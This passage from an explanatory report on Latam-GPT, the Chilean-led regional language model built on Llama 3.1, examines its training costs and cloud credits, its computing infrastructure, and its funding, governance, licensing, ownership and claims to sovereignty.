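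Starting from Llama saved the team more than the slides suggest. At the same price per chip-hour, training from scratch would have cost nearly seven times as much. If the shorter run cost US$360,000, the saving is about US$2 million, rather than the US$840,000 implied by the slides.

### Amazon's cloud credits

If CENIA had paid US$360,000 in cash for the run, it would have used 65% of the reported budget and left US$190,000 for three years of other work, including collecting text, negotiating agreements and building the benchmarks. That would have been enough only if other sources paid most of the salaries.

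Amazon Web Services (AWS) probably provided much of the computing as cloud credits. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?*, written before the launch, says Latam-GPT was running on AWS credits "worth $2M". The article gives no source for the amount, and neither AWS nor CENIA seems to have confirmed it.

The US$2 million figure is high but plausible. At US$4 a chip-hour, it would buy 500,000 chip-hours, more than five times what the main run needed. At US$10, it would buy 200,000, enough for two full runs and some experiments. Cloud companies often value credits at list prices, which are higher than what large customers pay, so the credits may have cost Amazon much less than US$2 million to provide. The team also needed computing to clean and sort the text, and some of the credits may have gone unused.

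The credits were probably not part of the US$550,000. When that figure was first reported, CENIA was planning to train the model at the University of Tarapacá, and it moved to Amazon's cloud later. Entrepreneur en Español listed the university's investment in a supercomputer separately from the US$550,000. If the credits were worth US$2 million, they were nearly four times the reported budget, and AWS gave more to the first model than CAF and CENIA together.

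AWS was also more visible at the launch than Levy Daniel's criticism suggests. Access Partnership lists it among the five organisations that presented the model, along with CAF, CENIA, Chile's government and Data Observatory. TVR also named AWS among the project's backers. An audience could therefore have known that Amazon supported Latam-GPT without learning that the model had been trained on its servers. (Microsoft's US$250,000 in Azure credits came eight months later and did not pay for the first version.)

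### Work, text and a base model that nobody billed for

Data Observatory, a Chilean nonprofit, contributed mainly engineering. The government, AWS and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez founded it to work with very large datasets, including those from the observatories in northern Chile. The university is also one of CENIA's founders. Data Observatory has not published a value for its work on the data systems and the training run. Its contribution may be difficult to separate from that of AWS, which co-founded it and also worked on the data systems.

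The time that people gave is even harder to value because CENIA has not published their hours, but it could be worth almost as much as the entire reported budget. If each of the nearly 200 specialists had worked on the project for ten eight-hour days, they would have given about 16,000 hours, worth about US$480,000 at US$30 an hour. Both the ten days and the US$30 are assumptions.

A university that lets a lecturer volunteer on Latam-GPT during paid hours is also paying for that work, even if no money reaches CENIA. Donated text has similar costs. A library may charge nothing for its files, but its staff still have to find them, check who owns the rights and prepare them for transfer. Scanned books also have to be converted to text. The partners bore these costs, which do not appear in any published total.

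The largest missing cost is what Meta spent developing Llama, none of which CENIA had to pay. According to the figures in Flórez's slides, Meta trained Llama on 52 times as many tokens as the team planned to use for Latam-GPT. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the original training needed about 52 times as much computing. At the rate implied by US$360,000 for the regional run, Meta's training would have cost about US$19 million, not counting its staff, data or failed experiments.

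The US$550,000 was roughly the cash needed to organise the project and adapt an existing model. Another group could not reproduce Latam-GPT for that amount unless it also had free cloud computing, donated text and many people whose salaries someone else paid. Rivero rightly says the project's funding is far smaller than the billions that US and Chinese companies invest, but this common comparison is misleading because those companies pay for their own base models, engineers and computers.

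## Money and computers after the launch

CENIA planned to train later versions of Latam-GPT in Chile instead of on Amazon's servers, using a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in the northern city of Arica. The machine was due to start operating in the first half of 2026, but in early December it was apparently still not running. In October, another US company, Microsoft, promised CENIA US$250,000 in cloud credits, which expire in February 2027. No government or development bank seems to have announced new money for the model since the launch.

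### The supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá

Two days after the launch, bne IntelliNews reported that installation of the US$4.5 million machine was under way. Almost ten months later, on 6 December, a Chilean radio programme interviewed David Laroze, a researcher at the university, about "the project to install" a high-performance computing centre in Arica, according to the summary in Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026). This wording suggests that the machine was not yet working. The summary does not mention Latam-GPT, so Laroze could have been discussing an extension or a different machine, but that seems unlikely because he has also represented the university in a computing project with CENIA. Neither institution appears to have announced a start date or explained the delay.

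The team trained the first version of Latam-GPT in Amazon's cloud, and there is no sign that the Arica machine has trained any version since. Some articles described the centre's planned role as if it were already doing this work. Intelligent CIO LATAM called it "one of the fundamental pillars" of the model's development, and in March 2026 Rivero presented it as the infrastructure behind Latam-GPT.

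The cost is also uncertain. Rivero writes that the university invested US$10 million in the centre, more than twice the US$4.5 million reported at the launch. The smaller figure may cover only the computer, and the larger one may also include the building, the power supply and later purchases. Rivero's wording suggests that the university paid, while Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America* mentions "millions of dollars in regional funding". "Regional" could mean Latin American, but Chile's regional governments also have development budgets and might support a computer in Arica. Both accounts could be true if the university bought the machine partly with a regional grant.

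The launch reports give the machine's price, US$4.5 million, but not its hardware. In March 2025, CENIA obtained a quotation for similar equipment of 815 million pesos before tax for three servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 processors. That was about US$290,000 a server at the exchange rate of the time. At that price, US$4.5 million would buy roughly 15 servers with 120 processors in total, if none of the money went on networking, storage or cooling. Such a machine could repeat Latam-GPT's continued pretraining, which used about 88,000 chip-hours, in about a month.

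Buying the machine for Latam-GPT alone would make little sense. At US$4 a chip-hour, US$4.5 million would rent enough computing for about 13 such runs, and the university also has to pay for electricity and technicians. The purchase is easier to justify if researchers in other fields keep the processors in use between runs. Delay weakens that case, because newer chips do more work for the same money and the machine loses value before anyone has used it.

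### Other computers in Chile

Besides relying on Arica, CENIA applied to ANID, the state research agency, for a machine of its own. *Foundational Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (FAIRR)* (Devia Manriquez, 2025) describes the application, which is the source of the 2025 quotation. CENIA would install the three servers at the Universidad Católica in Santiago. The University of Tarapacá would be one of the partners, represented by Laroze. CENIA and the institutions supporting the project would get 80% of the computing time, and other researchers would get the rest.

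With 24 processors, another training run like Latam-GPT's would take about five months, so this machine would be better suited to smaller models and experiments. It would still be good value. The application assumes 7,776 hours of use a year, or about 187,000 processor-hours in total. Renting that much computing time at US$4 per processor-hour would cost almost US$750,000 a year. Not counting power and staff, the servers would therefore pay for themselves in about 14 months. CENIA does not appear to have announced that it won the money.

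A larger machine may come from a separate state programme. In June 2025, Boric announced 14 billion pesos (about US$15 million) for two AI computing centres, to be paid through Corfo, the state's economic development agency. Each centre would receive half, according to Inria Chile (2025), which supports both projects and is the Chilean branch of a French research institute. The Universidad de Chile is to house the first centre, SCAI-Lab, in Santiago. CENIA and the University of Tarapacá belong to the consortium behind SCAI-Lab, and one of the centre's main purposes is training large AI models.

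The second centre, in Viña del Mar, is meant for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. It seems to have become the Centro Nacional Talasa, a US$10 million project that named its first general manager in November 2026 (Olmos, 2026, *Centro de supercómputo de IA en Viña del Mar*). Talasa will reserve part of its capacity for the state, so a ministry could in principle run Latam-GPT there, although CENIA is not among the organisations leading the project.

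SCAI-Lab looks like the best prospect for training a second version in Chile, because it has state money for this kind of work and CENIA is already a member. The University of La Serena, north of Santiago, seems a less likely option. El Mostrador's *Impulsan colaboración para fortalecer el supercómputo y la inteligencia artificial en Coquimbo* (2026) reported in September that the university and CENIA were exploring joint work on research, training and high-performance computing.

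### What Microsoft and CENIA agreed

Microsoft's offer is much smaller than any of these centres, but CENIA can use it now. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, and Soto signed a two-year memorandum of understanding, according to TEKIOS's *LatamGPT suma el respaldo de Microsoft* (2026). The first phase is the US$250,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab will advise on CENIA's technical plan and do joint research with universities and research centres in the consortium. The two sides also plan case studies in education, health and public services.

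A memorandum of understanding usually records what two organisations intend to do. Either can normally withdraw without owing damages, although the parties sometimes make individual clauses binding, such as those on confidentiality. Neither side seems to have published this one, so readers cannot check it for binding clauses.

| Part of the agreement | What the two sides have announced | What remains open |
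|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | US$250,000 until February 2027 | Any support for the remaining 20 months or so |
| Technical advice | The AI for Good Lab will guide CENIA's plan | How many people will help, and for how long |
| Research | Joint projects with the consortium's universities and centres | Topics, budgets and ownership of the results |
| Case studies | Education, health and public services | Which institutions will take part, and when |
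| Use of the model | Institutions can build on it | Licence and distribution terms |

The credits are the most definite part because they have an amount and an end date. The case studies are much vaguer, but CENIA may be able to start with Chilean municipalities. Brookings reported in November 2025 that several were testing Latam-GPT to reduce school dropout and improve health services. A published result from one of these tests would help CENIA raise money, since it can currently show funders a model and a list of partners but little evidence of public benefit.

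TeleSemana reported from the announcement that Latam-GPT already runs on Azure. The model was trained on Amazon's servers, but the finished model is a set of files that CENIA can copy from one cloud to another. The project has therefore moved from one US cloud company to another for part of its work. Soto said that openness makes the model "regional infrastructure and not a product", which is a fair description of software that other institutions can adapt, although the computers it runs on belong to Microsoft.

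Microsoft has its own reasons to help. For example, a ministry that tries Latam-GPT on Azure may stay as a paying customer. CENIA can best protect itself by keeping its software easy to move, so that it can leave Azure when the credits run out.

### What US$250,000 in credits can buy

The credits are worth about as much as CAF's reported contribution and 45% of the US$550,000 reported for the first model. Unlike CAF's money, they cannot pay for staff or scanning books. They are worth an eighth of the US$2 million in Amazon credits that one unconfirmed report attributed to the first version.

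The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier training cost estimate: H200 processors working at 40% of their peak speed. Azure's price for CENIA is not public, so the two prices show a plausible range.

| Possible use | Chip-hours | Cost at US$4 | Cost at US$10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion model on 1 billion tokens | 300 | US$1,200 | US$3,000 |
| Continued pretraining of an 8-billion model on 300 billion tokens | 10,000 | US$40,000 | US$100,000 |
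| Running one eight-processor server for 120 days | 23,000 | US$92,000 | US$230,000 |
| Repeating the main Latam-GPT run | 88,000 | US$350,000 | US$880,000 |

At either price, the credits would not pay for a repeat of the main run. They would keep one to three servers running from the end of October until the end of February, which fits TeleSemana's description of them as meant to cover computing infrastructure and the model's operating needs. They would also pay for many rounds of fine-tuning and the third stage of training that version 1.0 seems to have skipped.

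Training an 8-billion-parameter model might be an even better use of part of the credits, and it could serve as a cheap test before another large run. The model would store less knowledge than the large one, but many more universities and public offices could afford to run it. However, the four-month deadline leaves little time to prepare the text, train the model and test it.

### State support since the change of government

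José Antonio Kast, from the opposite side of Chilean politics, succeeded Boric in March 2026. The new government has not publicly abandoned CENIA. In October, its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, spoke at the presentation of the 2026 edition of CENIA's regional AI index. TeleSemana (2026) reported that she acknowledged the country's efforts in AI and discussed whether Chile could enter the semiconductor industry. "We should have started earlier," she said. The article cites Latam-GPT as an example of a shared public good but mentions no new state money for it.

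ANID's grant, CENIA's largest source of money, was due to run until 2025, and it is unclear whether ANID renewed it. CENIA was still signing agreements and presenting its index in October 2026, so it evidently had money to operate, but not necessarily enough to build another model.

Talasa has appointed a manager, which suggests that at least one of the computing centres announced under Boric has survived the change of government. The Chilean state therefore still supports AI in some form, but its visible support goes to computing centres. Chile has no dedicated budget for its national AI strategy. According to the index, 85% of the countries it covers have such a strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have funded theirs.

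Brazil would be the obvious partner to ask for computing because it has around 90% of the region's graphics processor capacity, according to the index, and its 2025 agreement with Chile included shared access to supercomputers. There is no public evidence that the team has trained Latam-GPT on a Brazilian machine. UNESCO's agreement with CENIA has no announced funding, although AI Spectrum India reported that Latam-GPT is to become a key tool of UNESCO's new regional observatory on AI in education.

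### Whether the funding will last

Doubts about the project's future began before the launch. In November 2025, Brookings argued that AI models need constant updates and asked whether Latin American institutions could keep investing. It also warned that the project depended on cooperation that would have to outlast "political and funding cycles". Rivero questioned whether governments would stay committed when their leaders and budgets changed. In May 2026, Levy Daniel complained more specifically that CENIA had published nothing about how it would keep funding the model or sustain the group of institutions around it.

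Her complaint still mostly holds. The Microsoft agreement addresses it most clearly so far, but the only sum announced covers about four months of the two-year memorandum. CENIA also does not appear to have published a budget or a date for a second version trained on new text.

The project has fared better on Rivero's point, since it has continued through a change of government in Chile. This was a weak test, however, because the other governments had promised little or no cash that they could withdraw. His comparison with the abandoned UNASUR fibre-optic network is also imperfect. That network needed several governments to build and pay for connected pieces, so a dispute between them could stop all of it. To make the first model, CENIA needed one development bank, a cloud company and its own income. This protects Latam-GPT from disputes between 15 countries but makes it heavily dependent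 on CENIA.

One new run a year and one server working all year would cost about US$630,000 at US$4 a chip-hour, before salaries. That is more than the reported budget for the first version and about a quarter of CENIA's base income in 2024, but only about 4% of what Chile committed to the two computing centres in 2025. If SCAI-Lab opens and gives CENIA enough time on its processors, CENIA could avoid most of this cost.

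Salaries are a harder problem than computing. Brookings points out that many of the region's AI researchers leave for better-paid jobs in richer countries, and neither cloud credits nor a supercomputer gives them a reason to stay. An engineer who can run a 70-billion-parameter training job is especially easy for a foreign company to hire. With even a one-year gap in CENIA's funding, the project could therefore lose the skills that were one of the best reasons for building the model.

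Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights could keep using them during such a gap, but CENIA would no longer be able to update the model or run it for others. When the Azure credits expire in February 2027, the centre will have to obtain more, start paying for Azure or move the model to another machine.

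## Who decides, who owns the results and who may use them

Latam-GPT does not appear to have its own legal body, charter or board. CENIA signs separate agreements with universities, companies and international organisations, and Chile's science ministry signs others with governments. CENIA makes most of the technical decisions. Anyone can download and use the model, even commercially, subject to Meta's licence terms for Llama 3.1.

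### The agreement behind the project

The closest thing to a founding document is an agreement that the science ministry (MinCiencia), CENIA and CAF signed in April 2025. The agreement does not seem to be public, but MinCiencia summarises it in a report on its work from 2022 to 2026. The ministry commissions the project, CENIA carries it out and CAF contributes US$250,000, the same figure Rivero gave.

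"Commissions" probably overstates the ministry's control. CENIA proposed the model in 2023, and the ministry adopted the idea because it fitted the national AI policy. By the time the three parties signed, CENIA had already announced the project and spent more than a year collecting text.

The agreement provides for four products: version 1.0 of the model, a report on the region's capabilities, a final technical report and a report from an "Interregional Committee". CAF pays in instalments, and MinCiencia expected a compliance report in February 2026 to release the second payment. This gave CAF some influence over the timetable, but there is no sign that it shaped the model's design.

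The committee is the only joint body that anyone has publicly proposed. It would set up shared governance, define priorities and coordinate the project's expansion. The ministry recommended forming it once at least four countries had signed up. According to the ministry's own list, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Peru and Costa Rica had already signed memoranda by 18 December 2025. Neither CENIA nor the ministry seems to have announced the committee since then, or said how many seats it would have or how it would vote. It is unclear who could write the committee's report, and the agreement with CAF was due to end in 2026.

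Below the level of governments, the project consists of separate contracts between CENIA and each partner. MinCiencia counted 41 formal agreements on data and technical work, another 30 in preparation and seven that were inactive. The total of 78 is close to the "more than 75 institutions" on the model card. The card's figure may therefore include partners that had not signed or had stopped taking part, unless CENIA completed most of the pending agreements in the meantime. Soto announced 65 "formal alliances" at the launch, which is also hard to reconcile with 41 agreements, although the ministry's count could be a few months older.

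CENIA also signs agreements for the project on its own. Its chief operating officer, Mónica Soto Pérez, signed the one with UNESCO, according to AI Spectrum India, and its director signed the one with Microsoft. The highest authority over Latam-GPT is presumably CENIA's board, whose seats go to Chilean universities, Chilean industry and CENIA's own people. A partner in Peru or Uruguay can withhold its text but has no documented vote on other decisions.

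OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models for Europe, is organised much more formally. It has 20 named partners, coordinated by Charles University in Prague, and a published budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU pays €20.6 million. The EU's standard grant agreement is also public. Under its rules, partners own the results they produce, the coordinator deals with the European Commission, and the partners must agree among themselves how to take decisions. They usually do that in a separate private contract, so outsiders cannot read all the rules. Such rules take months to negotiate, and CENIA might never have started if it had needed 15 countries to agree on them first.

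### How the ministry brought in other governments

Researchers had recruited most of the early partners, but they could not sign on behalf of a state. MinCiencia handled the agreements that required a state's signature, with help from Chile's embassies, and it lists seven agreements.

| Country | Who signed for it | Type | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Science ministry | Memorandum | 22 April 2025 |
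| Dominican Republic | Government technology office | Memorandum | 22 October 2025 |
| Peru | Presidency of the Council of Ministers | Memorandum | 22 November 2025 |
| Mexico | Science ministry | Letter of intent | 4 December 2025 |
| Costa Rica | Science and telecommunications ministry | Memorandum | 18 December 2025 |
| Panama | Science secretariat | Memorandum | 5 February 2026 |
| Colombia | Information technology ministry | Memorandum | 10 February 2026, marked "possible" |

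Six of the seven dates fall in the last four months before the launch. The ministry evidently wanted governments to commit by the ceremony, and it finished its report too close to the event to confirm Colombia's signature. The list includes the Dominican Republic and Panama, which press accounts of the partners had left out. Mexico, the second most populous country in the region, gave only a letter of intent, even though Mexican research centres were among the earliest partners.

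The ministry was still talking to Uruguay and Bolivia, and it had contacted Paraguay, Ecuador, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Jamaica. Jamaica would be the first English-speaking Caribbean country to join.

Some of these contacts probably came from earlier work on AI ethics. In October 2023, Chile, UNESCO and CAF brought officials from 24 countries to a summit in Santiago. The governments created a permanent working group on AI ethics and agreed in 2024 to hold ministerial summits every year. Latam-GPT has no comparable arrangement, and the working group has no documented authority over it.

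Costa Rica's memorandum is the only one whose terms are known in any detail. El Ciudadano reported that each side had 30 days to name a technical representative. Costa Rica chose an office in its science ministry, and Chile chose CENIA, so a private corporation represents the Chilean state. The representatives coordinate local institutions and add datasets to a shared collection. Neither country has to provide extra money. The memorandum lasts one year and renews automatically for up to four, so the first renewal is due in December 2026.

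A government loses very little by signing on these terms, which helps explain how Chile collected so many signatures so quickly. It also gains little control, as the published summary of the memorandum does not mention any say over the model's design, release or licence.

### Who took the main decisions

No minutes or decision records are public. The table is based on the ministry's report, the model card and statements by people in the project.

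| Decision | Who apparently took it | Known basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | CENIA | Trial models and computing estimates |
| Admission of text | Owners gave permission, CENIA selected | Agreements, official letters and automatic filters |
| Launch on 10 February | Probably CENIA and the government | None published |
| Release of the weights in May | CENIA | None published |
| Licence | Meta, once CENIA had chosen Llama | Terms of Llama 3.1 |
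| Cloud provider | CENIA, working with Data Observatory | The Arica computer was not ready |
| Second version | Nobody yet, as far as is known | Recommendations from the ministry |

The choice of base model is the best documented decision. According to MinCiencia, CENIA defined the architecture, considered sizes between 50 and 70 billion parameters, and trained preliminary models with 8 and 70 billion, so the 50 billion that the press reported in 2025 was probably one of the options. The ministry names Llama 3.3 as the base model, but the model card lists Llama 3.1. Meta released Llama 3.3 only in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, so a team planning continued pretraining had good reason to use 3.1 instead. The ministry may have recorded an earlier plan or confused the two versions.

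Data required permission from many more people. The ministry sent more than 20 official letters asking Chilean public bodies and academic institutions to open their data. Of the 16 entries in its table of replies, 14 ended with permission to scrape the institution's website (copy its pages automatically). The finance ministry had not replied for itself, but five bodies under it had agreed. The national heritage service, which runs Chile's National Library, was still negotiating in August 2025, the latest date given. Its collections would probably be more valuable for the model than all the ministries' web pages.

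The data gathering appears slower and more bureaucratic in the letters than in the launch speeches. The health ministry took almost eight months to agree. Its permission and two others arrived in mid-December 2025, so the text they covered may have come too late for version 1.0.

CENIA decided how to use the text once it was available. Spanish accounted for 46.9% of the computing used to process the collection, English for 28.5%, Portuguese for 22.1% and program code for 2.6%. CENIA does not appear to have explained why English had a larger share than Portuguese. Keeping some English is a sensible way to preserve Llama's existing knowledge, and much of the technical text in the collection was in English. Still, a Brazilian partner with a vote might have asked for a different balance.

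Nobody has said who set the launch date. The government had a reason to want it in February, because Boric left office in March. CENIA also had to send its compliance report to CAF in March. These dates could explain why the ceremony took place more than three months before the weights were released. This evidence is circumstantial, and CENIA may have needed the extra time to finish fine-tuning and documentation.

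Amazon seems to have been chosen for practical reasons, since the Arica computer was not ready. MinCiencia says that computer will have 96 Nvidia H200 processors in 12 servers. There seems to have been no public tender or comparison of cloud companies, though if Amazon was donating the computing, there may have been little reason for one.

The lack of rules matters most for the next version. Two days after the launch, Access Partnership's list of open questions included who owns maintenance and how updates are decided, and nobody appears to have answered either. The outgoing ministry recommended planning a second version with a larger corpus, better tests and "new modalities", presumably images or speech. It also wanted more text from Central America and the Caribbean islands, and advised its successors to check the model's documentation and test results regularly. The new government, from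 the opposite political side, has not said whether it will follow these suggestions. Microsoft's staff are now advising on CENIA's technical plan. Unless the committee is set up, whoever offers computers will probably have more influence over version 2 than any partner country.

### What users have to do under Meta's licence

According to its model card, Latam-GPT is licensed under the Llama 3.1 Community License, which Meta published in July 2024. Meta allows others to modify and redistribute Llama only under these terms, so CENIA's choice of base model determined the licence.

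Use is free of charge, and the card on Hugging Face lists commercial applications among the intended uses. The main duties are these:

- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must include a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama" prominently.
- Anyone who uses the model or its answers to train another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama".
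- Users must obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy.
- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.

The naming rule explains the awkward file name Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. A health ministry that fine-tuned Latam-GPT on its own guidelines and shared the result would also have to start the model's name with "Llama", the name of a US company's product. Read literally, the rule also seems to cover Wayra, the project's text-rating tool, because the team trained it on scores from a small Llama model. Wayra's name doesn't start with "Llama", but Meta does not seem to have complained.

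The user limit affects only a few of the world's largest companies, probably none of them Latin American. Meta counts users as of a fixed date, so a company that passed 700 million users later would not need permission.

The acceptable use policy matters more to governments. Meta forbids using the model for military purposes, espionage or operating critical infrastructure, practising medicine or law with it without a licence, and passing off its text as human writing. A state electricity company could use Latam-GPT to answer customers' letters but not to control the grid. Meta, not CENIA, decides which states get exceptions. In late 2024, it made one for US national security agencies and later extended it to some allied governments, mainly in Europe and Asia.

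If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end that user's licence, and the user must then delete the model. California law governs disputes. On the model card, CENIA also warns that developers should not let the model make critical decisions without human supervision, and that they need extra controls in areas such as health, justice and finance.

Enforcing any of this is hard once the files are public. An account on Hugging Face named "aaaaaaaaaaaaa" appears to have reposted the whole model with CENIA's model card still attached. The hosting company Featherless also offers the model. The licence allows both to redistribute it without CENIA's permission.

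### Who owns the model

Meta keeps its rights in Llama. Under the licence, people who modify Llama own their modifications as far as Meta is concerned. The changes made by training on regional text therefore belong to someone in the project, but the public documents do not identify the owner. The model card gives a CENIA email address and credits the "LatamGPT Team", but it names only Meta as a copyright holder.

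CENIA is the most likely owner of the model, since its people led the training and it publishes the model. But Data Observatory and Amazon Web Services helped with the technical work, university staff contributed their time, and the ministry commissioned version 1.0. Contracts often give the party that commissions work rights over it. Only the unpublished agreements could show who owns the model, and in many countries it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

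Ownership hardly matters to someone who just wants to use version 1.0, because the licence already permits this. It would matter if CENIA lost its funding and another institution wanted to take over the name, the website or the unpublished corpus. The partners presumably still own their archives, and CENIA could pass them on only where its agreements allow it.

### Whether Latam-GPT is "open source"

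In June 2025, Marca Chile (2025) called the project "free and open source". Rivero and Brookings also used the term, as did Linna (2026) in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, published on the European Commission's observatory for open-source software.

Latam-GPT is not open source by the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that definition, does not allow a licence to exclude particular users or purposes. Meta's licence for Llama excludes some of each, so the initiative has rejected the claim that Llama is open source. The initiative's separate October 2024 definition for AI systems also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. CENIA has not yet published either for Latam-GPT.

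Meta calls Llama open source, and many people use the term for any model they can download and change. The practical difference is small for a university or a small company in Bogotá, which can run the model, adapt it and sell a service based on it without paying anybody. The missing documentation is a bigger problem for them than the licence, because they cannot check what the model learned from or repeat the training with better text.

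"Open weights" is the accurate term for Latam-GPT. CENIA could remove much of the dispute by building a second version on one of the many Qwen models that Alibaba releases under Apache 2.0, and releasing it under the same licence. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with no user limit, no list of banned purposes and no rule about names. In October 2026, TeleSemana noted that the memorandum with Microsoft does not specify the licence or distribution terms for third parties. Version 1.0 already has a licence, so this omission mainly affects later versions.

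### What CENIA promised to publish

In a set of slides, Flórez promised open-source code, an open training dataset and open benchmarks. The model card added a technical report to this list, and the agreement with CAF provided for several more documents.

| Item | Where it was promised | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Launch statements | Released in May |
| Benchmarks | Flórez's slides | Versions of Trueque and CHOCLO are available |
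| Training code | Flórez's slides | Some tools for preparing text; no full training code found |
| Technical report on the model | Model card, "soon" | Not found |
| Corpus and data catalogue | Model card, "soon" | Not found |
| Final technical report for CAF | April 2025 agreement | Not found |
| Reports on regional capabilities and from the committee | April 2025 agreement | Not found |

CENIA may have delivered the reports to CAF privately, since no known term of the agreement requires it to publish them. The ethics review also does not seem to be public. MinCiencia says the review covered 114 cases from the international literature, identified 22 risks for language models and led to draft rules on licensing, banned content and audits.

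The technical report is the most useful of the missing items. It could give the learning rates, the mix of general and regional text, and the scores before and after each stage of training, which could help a team in another region avoid repeating CENIA's mistakes. Unlike the corpus, the report contains no partner's private archive, so permissions are unlikely to explain the six-month delay. It is more likely that a small team has moved on to other work.

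### The dispute over sovereignty

Chile's government presented Latam-GPT as a matter of sovereignty. "Here we're defending our identity and our right to exist," Boric said at the launch, according to Rivero. TVR described the central message as Latin America moving from spectator to active participant in developing AI. Levy Daniel quotes the project's website as offering "an open alternative to the dominance of big tech companies".

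The practical argument for Latam-GPT is stronger than the slogans. A ministry that uses ChatGPT sends its text to a US company, cannot see or change the model's parameters, and has to accept new prices and rules. It can run Latam-GPT on its own computers and adapt it. Access Partnership makes this point about sensitive public services, where governments may want local oversight. But a ministry could also run and adapt plain Llama, which weakens this argument as well as Flórez's argument about control.

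Critics first point to the project's reliance on Meta's base model and Amazon's servers, which fits badly with some of the project's claims. An early project page on Hugging Face called Latam-GPT "the first foundation model created completely within Latin America", and Flórez's slides still describe it as the first foundation model trained in the region. Brookings adds that a model adapted from another inherits the original's cultural biases and its way of splitting words into tokens.

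Levy Daniel criticises the lack of disclosure at the launch and complains that the project never defined what it meant by sovereignty. She cites work on "strategic interdependence", the idea that a country should choose deliberately which parts of AI to own and which to rent or share. Canada did something like this when it specified what computing it needed to procure locally. CENIA has not published a similar list. In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) also used the launch to ask what the region should prioritise.

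She also argues that if Latam-GPT cannot compete, people will keep choosing the dominant models and Latin America will remain a consumer. Rivero calls this tension "the sovereignty paradox," in which a project can have political appeal but little effect on what people use because the AI market rewards scale and early entry.

CENIA replies that it was never trying to win those users. Durán explained in July why the project does not seek to compete with other initiatives (Bove, 2026, *Inteligencia artificial*). Soto told WIRED that success by 2030 would mean organisations applying the technology, for example in schools. This is reasonable, because a region can buy most of its AI and still build some of it. A hospital system based on Latam-GPT would count as a success even if all the hospital's doctors also used ChatGPT. But the argument depends on such systems existing, and so far there are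 pilots and announcements but hardly any published results.

The existing model, version 1.0, is fairly safe from decisions by foreign companies. Meta cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, and it can end the licence only of users who break its terms. Amazon and Microsoft can stop giving credits, but CENIA can move the files. A second version is much more exposed, since it would need a very large amount of computing and a new base model that somebody else has chosen to release. Levy Daniel asks whether the project will keep relying on foreign models, and CENIA has not publicly answered.

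Her question about who owns what also applies within Latin America. Brookings calls Latam-GPT "federated" because each country can adapt a shared base to its own needs. In the same article, Brookings argues that cross-country projects such as Singapore's SEA-LION succeed when governance is centralised and resources are ample. Latam-GPT is already centralised under a Chilean corporation with a Chilean board. Centralisation probably helped the project finish a model on a small budget, but it is an odd basis for regional sovereignty. Costa Rica, for example, can download the parameters and use them as it likes within Meta's terms, but it has no more formal say over CENIA's next model than over Meta's.
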